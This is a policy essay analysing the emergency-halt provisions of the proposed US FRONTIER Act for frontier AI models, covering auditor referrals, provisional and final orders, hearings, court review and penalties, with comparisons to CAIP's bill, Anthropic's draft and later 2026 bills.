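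This could also penalise developers for being candid. Every three months, large developers would have to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. If a candid summary described a present catastrophic risk, it could provide grounds for a halt.

A judge might still read "imminent" as a limit on the emergency power. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition. Congress could avoid the argument by allowing an order only when serious harm could occur before the ordinary audit process could prevent it.

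### From the auditor's referral to the provisional order

The process can begin with an auditor. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organization". If the auditor decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. By contrast, CAIP's 2024 bill left the testing of medium-concern systems to their developers.

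The Act gives auditors a legal reason not to raise an alarm, though the sponsors probably didn't intend this. It protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, but it has no provision on lawsuits by a developer that lost money because of a false alarm. Congress could extend the protection to referrals made in good faith.

The Secretary can also act without a referral, after making a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would license the auditors, but can overrule that official. CAIP would have given the first decision to the head of a specialist agency, who would know more about AI than the Secretary but have less influence in the cabinet.

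Before issuing an order, the Secretary must give the company notice, some kind of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The Act sets no minimum time for this, so an afternoon might be enough. If the danger is too imminent, the Secretary can skip these steps, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the company a chance to fix the problem. Mowshowitz's account of CAIP's emergency section doesn't mention notice.

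The provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days, compared with the Administrator's two months under CAIP's bill. It must identify the model, describe the source of the danger and state what would end the order. The Secretary could make it narrow, for example by barring one category of users or by allowing training to continue only while the company keeps the weights on an isolated network. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. Without that rule, a company could avoid the order by copying the dangerous abilities into a new model.

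CAIP's list of measures went as far as seizing model weights and stopping the whole industry, neither of which the FRONTIER Act provides for. Each of its orders applies to a named developer, so a Secretary worried about a training method that every company used would need a separate case against each one. That would be slow in an emergency, but it would protect a company whose only connection to the danger was being in the same industry.

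The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different. The published accounts of CAIP's bill include no such rule, so the bill may allow consecutive two-month orders.

### The hearing and the final order

A company has 10 days from receiving a provisional order to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. None of the accounts of CAIP's bill mentions an equivalent. New York's suspension law failed in *Barry v. Barchi* partly because it set no date for a hearing, so this deadline would also help the government defend the Act.

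At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In federal contracting rules, that phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly easy test to meet. The Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, but the company gets all the information the Secretary relied on. The Act makes no exception here for classified material, so a Secretary acting on an intelligence tip would have to disclose it to the company or support the order with other evidence.

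The hearing deadline would be hard for the Secretary to ignore. Once a company has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the matter. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the company can resume work. Delay therefore favours the company, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal. However, an overwhelmed department could miss the deadline and let a company resume work on a dangerous model.

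A final order requires a full written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. CAIP's bill apparently requires neither.

The final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding based on current facts. CAIP's stop would have needed an act of Congress to continue after about 14 months. To keep a stop going that long under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to renew the final order four times, and a company could challenge each renewal in court. An order that officials had forgotten about would probably lapse, but these requirements probably wouldn't stop an official determined to keep one. Congress would receive a copy of every order and renewal within three days but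 would not vote on any of them.

The Secretary must lift all or part of an order once the company meets the stated conditions or the danger has passed. A company can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Neither CAIP's bill, as its readers describe it, nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to lift an order early.

### The calendar of one halt

The Act would not cover the small developer whose model jumped from 22 to 74 percent on a biology benchmark in a month, because its training run was 6 percent of the threshold. Suppose the same jump happens at one of the largest companies. Training the model has already taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and nobody outside the company has access to it.

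| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 days before | The auditor decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 days before | The auditor refers the matter to the Secretary, just within the 72 hours |
| 2 days before | The Secretary gives notice; the company offers a new test but refuses to pause training |
| 0 | The company receives a provisional order |
| 10 | The company asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
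| 40 | The Secretary upholds the order on the last possible day |
| 43 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the company can sue |
| 133 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it on a new finding |

The day 0 order stops training, keeps the weights on isolated machines and requires a second test with new questions. Under its terms, a score below 40 percent on that test would end the halt. If the model scores 33 percent on day 15, the first result was probably a fluke, and the Secretary must lift the order. If it scores 76 percent, the case for a final order is much stronger.

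By day 90, the company believes it has removed the dangerous knowledge and applies to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer by day 104. A refusal would need written reasons, and a renewal on day 133 could not rely on the March test, because the company has changed the model since then. CAIP's bill apparently did not require anyone to tell a halted company what result would let it restart sooner.

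The company would have done better to ask for a hearing at once, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If it had applied on day 1, the Secretary would have had to decide by day 31 and issue a final order by day 38.

### Courts, penalties and other federal powers

The Act bars courts from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary never does, there is no ordinary review. A Secretary acting in bad faith could therefore stop a company for 45 days while a rival launched a product, then let the order lapse. CAIP's bill apparently had no such bar, so a company halted under it could probably have gone to court on the first day.

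The Act makes an exception for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether this covers a company in Anthropic's position, which would claim that officials used a valid power to punish it for its views. A judge would probably hear the case, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. Congress should still make the exception's scope explicit, given what happened in 2026.

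After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only on ordinary grounds, such as a failure to consider the evidence. This process is more orderly than the general lawsuit that CAIP's bill would have left to a company, but it comes later.

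Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act. A wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison, the low end of CAIP's range of sentences. The order would also bind anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it, so a cloud company that kept supplying the chips could face the same penalties. It would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights and were acting on their own. The FRONTIER Act does not compensate halted companies or require developers to have a working shutdown switch.

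Under CAIP's bill, officials could avoid its limits by using another law, and one clause in the FRONTIER Act addresses this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the emergency section as the "exclusive means" for any federal actor, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A company could ask the Washington court to block any restriction that bypassed the procedure.

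Whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. It would have covered June's export controls on Mythos and Fable if the government had cited the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, but not clearly if it had cited competition with China. It would not have addressed the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. It therefore achieves only part of what the Center for American Progress wanted.

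### Support and doubts

The sponsors' July announcement, which Capitol Releases carried, quoted supporters of the bill. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, praised the idea of a competitive market of auditors "who the government can actually count on". The Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward". Early critics had objected mainly to the sponsors' plans to override state law. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that the introduced text incorporated some of their feedback.

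Many safety groups wanted more than audits. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute, Encode and others sent the Senate a letter with their minimum terms for a federal law, including binding safety standards written by the government (ARI, 2026). The groups did not ask for an emergency power in the letter. Putting standards first is sensible because officials would need to halt fewer models if companies already had to meet a standard.

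The Commerce Department might also struggle to use the power well. Within 45 days, its staff would have to hold a hearing, assess a model that even its developers may not understand, and write a finding that can withstand a court challenge. The Act provides no budget for this work, and the fees developers pay cover only the cost of registering them.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders as soon as the Act became law, but would have to wait for information from auditors. The department would have 180 days to write rules for auditors and would then have to license some. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one, so the first mandatory referral might come 18 months after enactment. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on the companies' own reports, government testers and whistleblowers. CAIP's new agency would have had a similar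 problem at the start.

### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

The clearest response from industry was a competing bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in draft, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let the government stop a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

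Anthropic's draft differs in who decides, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the auditors, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, as Hashim (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

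Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same promise.

Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. He may be right, but a company that a federal judge found to be the victim of official retaliation has good reason to want a judge involved. Going to court first is also fairly normal. California's SB 1047 would have required it, and judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. The weakness of Anthropic's draft is that it requires officials to make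 a detailed case at the start, when they know least, and has the judge decide technical questions alone.

A better arrangement would borrow from both bills. The Secretary could stop a model immediately for about a week, and a judge would then decide whether the stop should continue while the department completed its hearing. That would remove the 45-day gap in the FRONTIER Act without requiring officials to prove a catastrophe before acting.

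### The bills of November and December 2026

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. By early December, Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They do not say whether it keeps the 45-day and 90-day limits.

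Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could stop a release by withholding approval, without declaring an emergency. Of the new bills, it is the closest to CAIP's deployment permit. It puts the burden of delay on the developer. But requiring approval for release does not by itself help when the danger appears during training, as it did in the invented case.

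The SAFE AI Act goes further, as its discussion draft would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halt orders. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists the bill's three sponsors, of whom Celeste Maloy is the only Republican.

The draft adds a way to slow development without an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. Such a limit would resemble CAIP's routine duty to stop training when a model reaches 80 percent on a benchmark, except that it would cover the speed of improvement as well as the level reached. A jump of 52 points in a month could breach it on the day of the test, before any official had decided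 whether the danger was imminent.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but object to its timetable. The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The draft would eventually place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a surprising test result as soon as the engineers did. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would have trouble knowing which model to halt during those 18 months.
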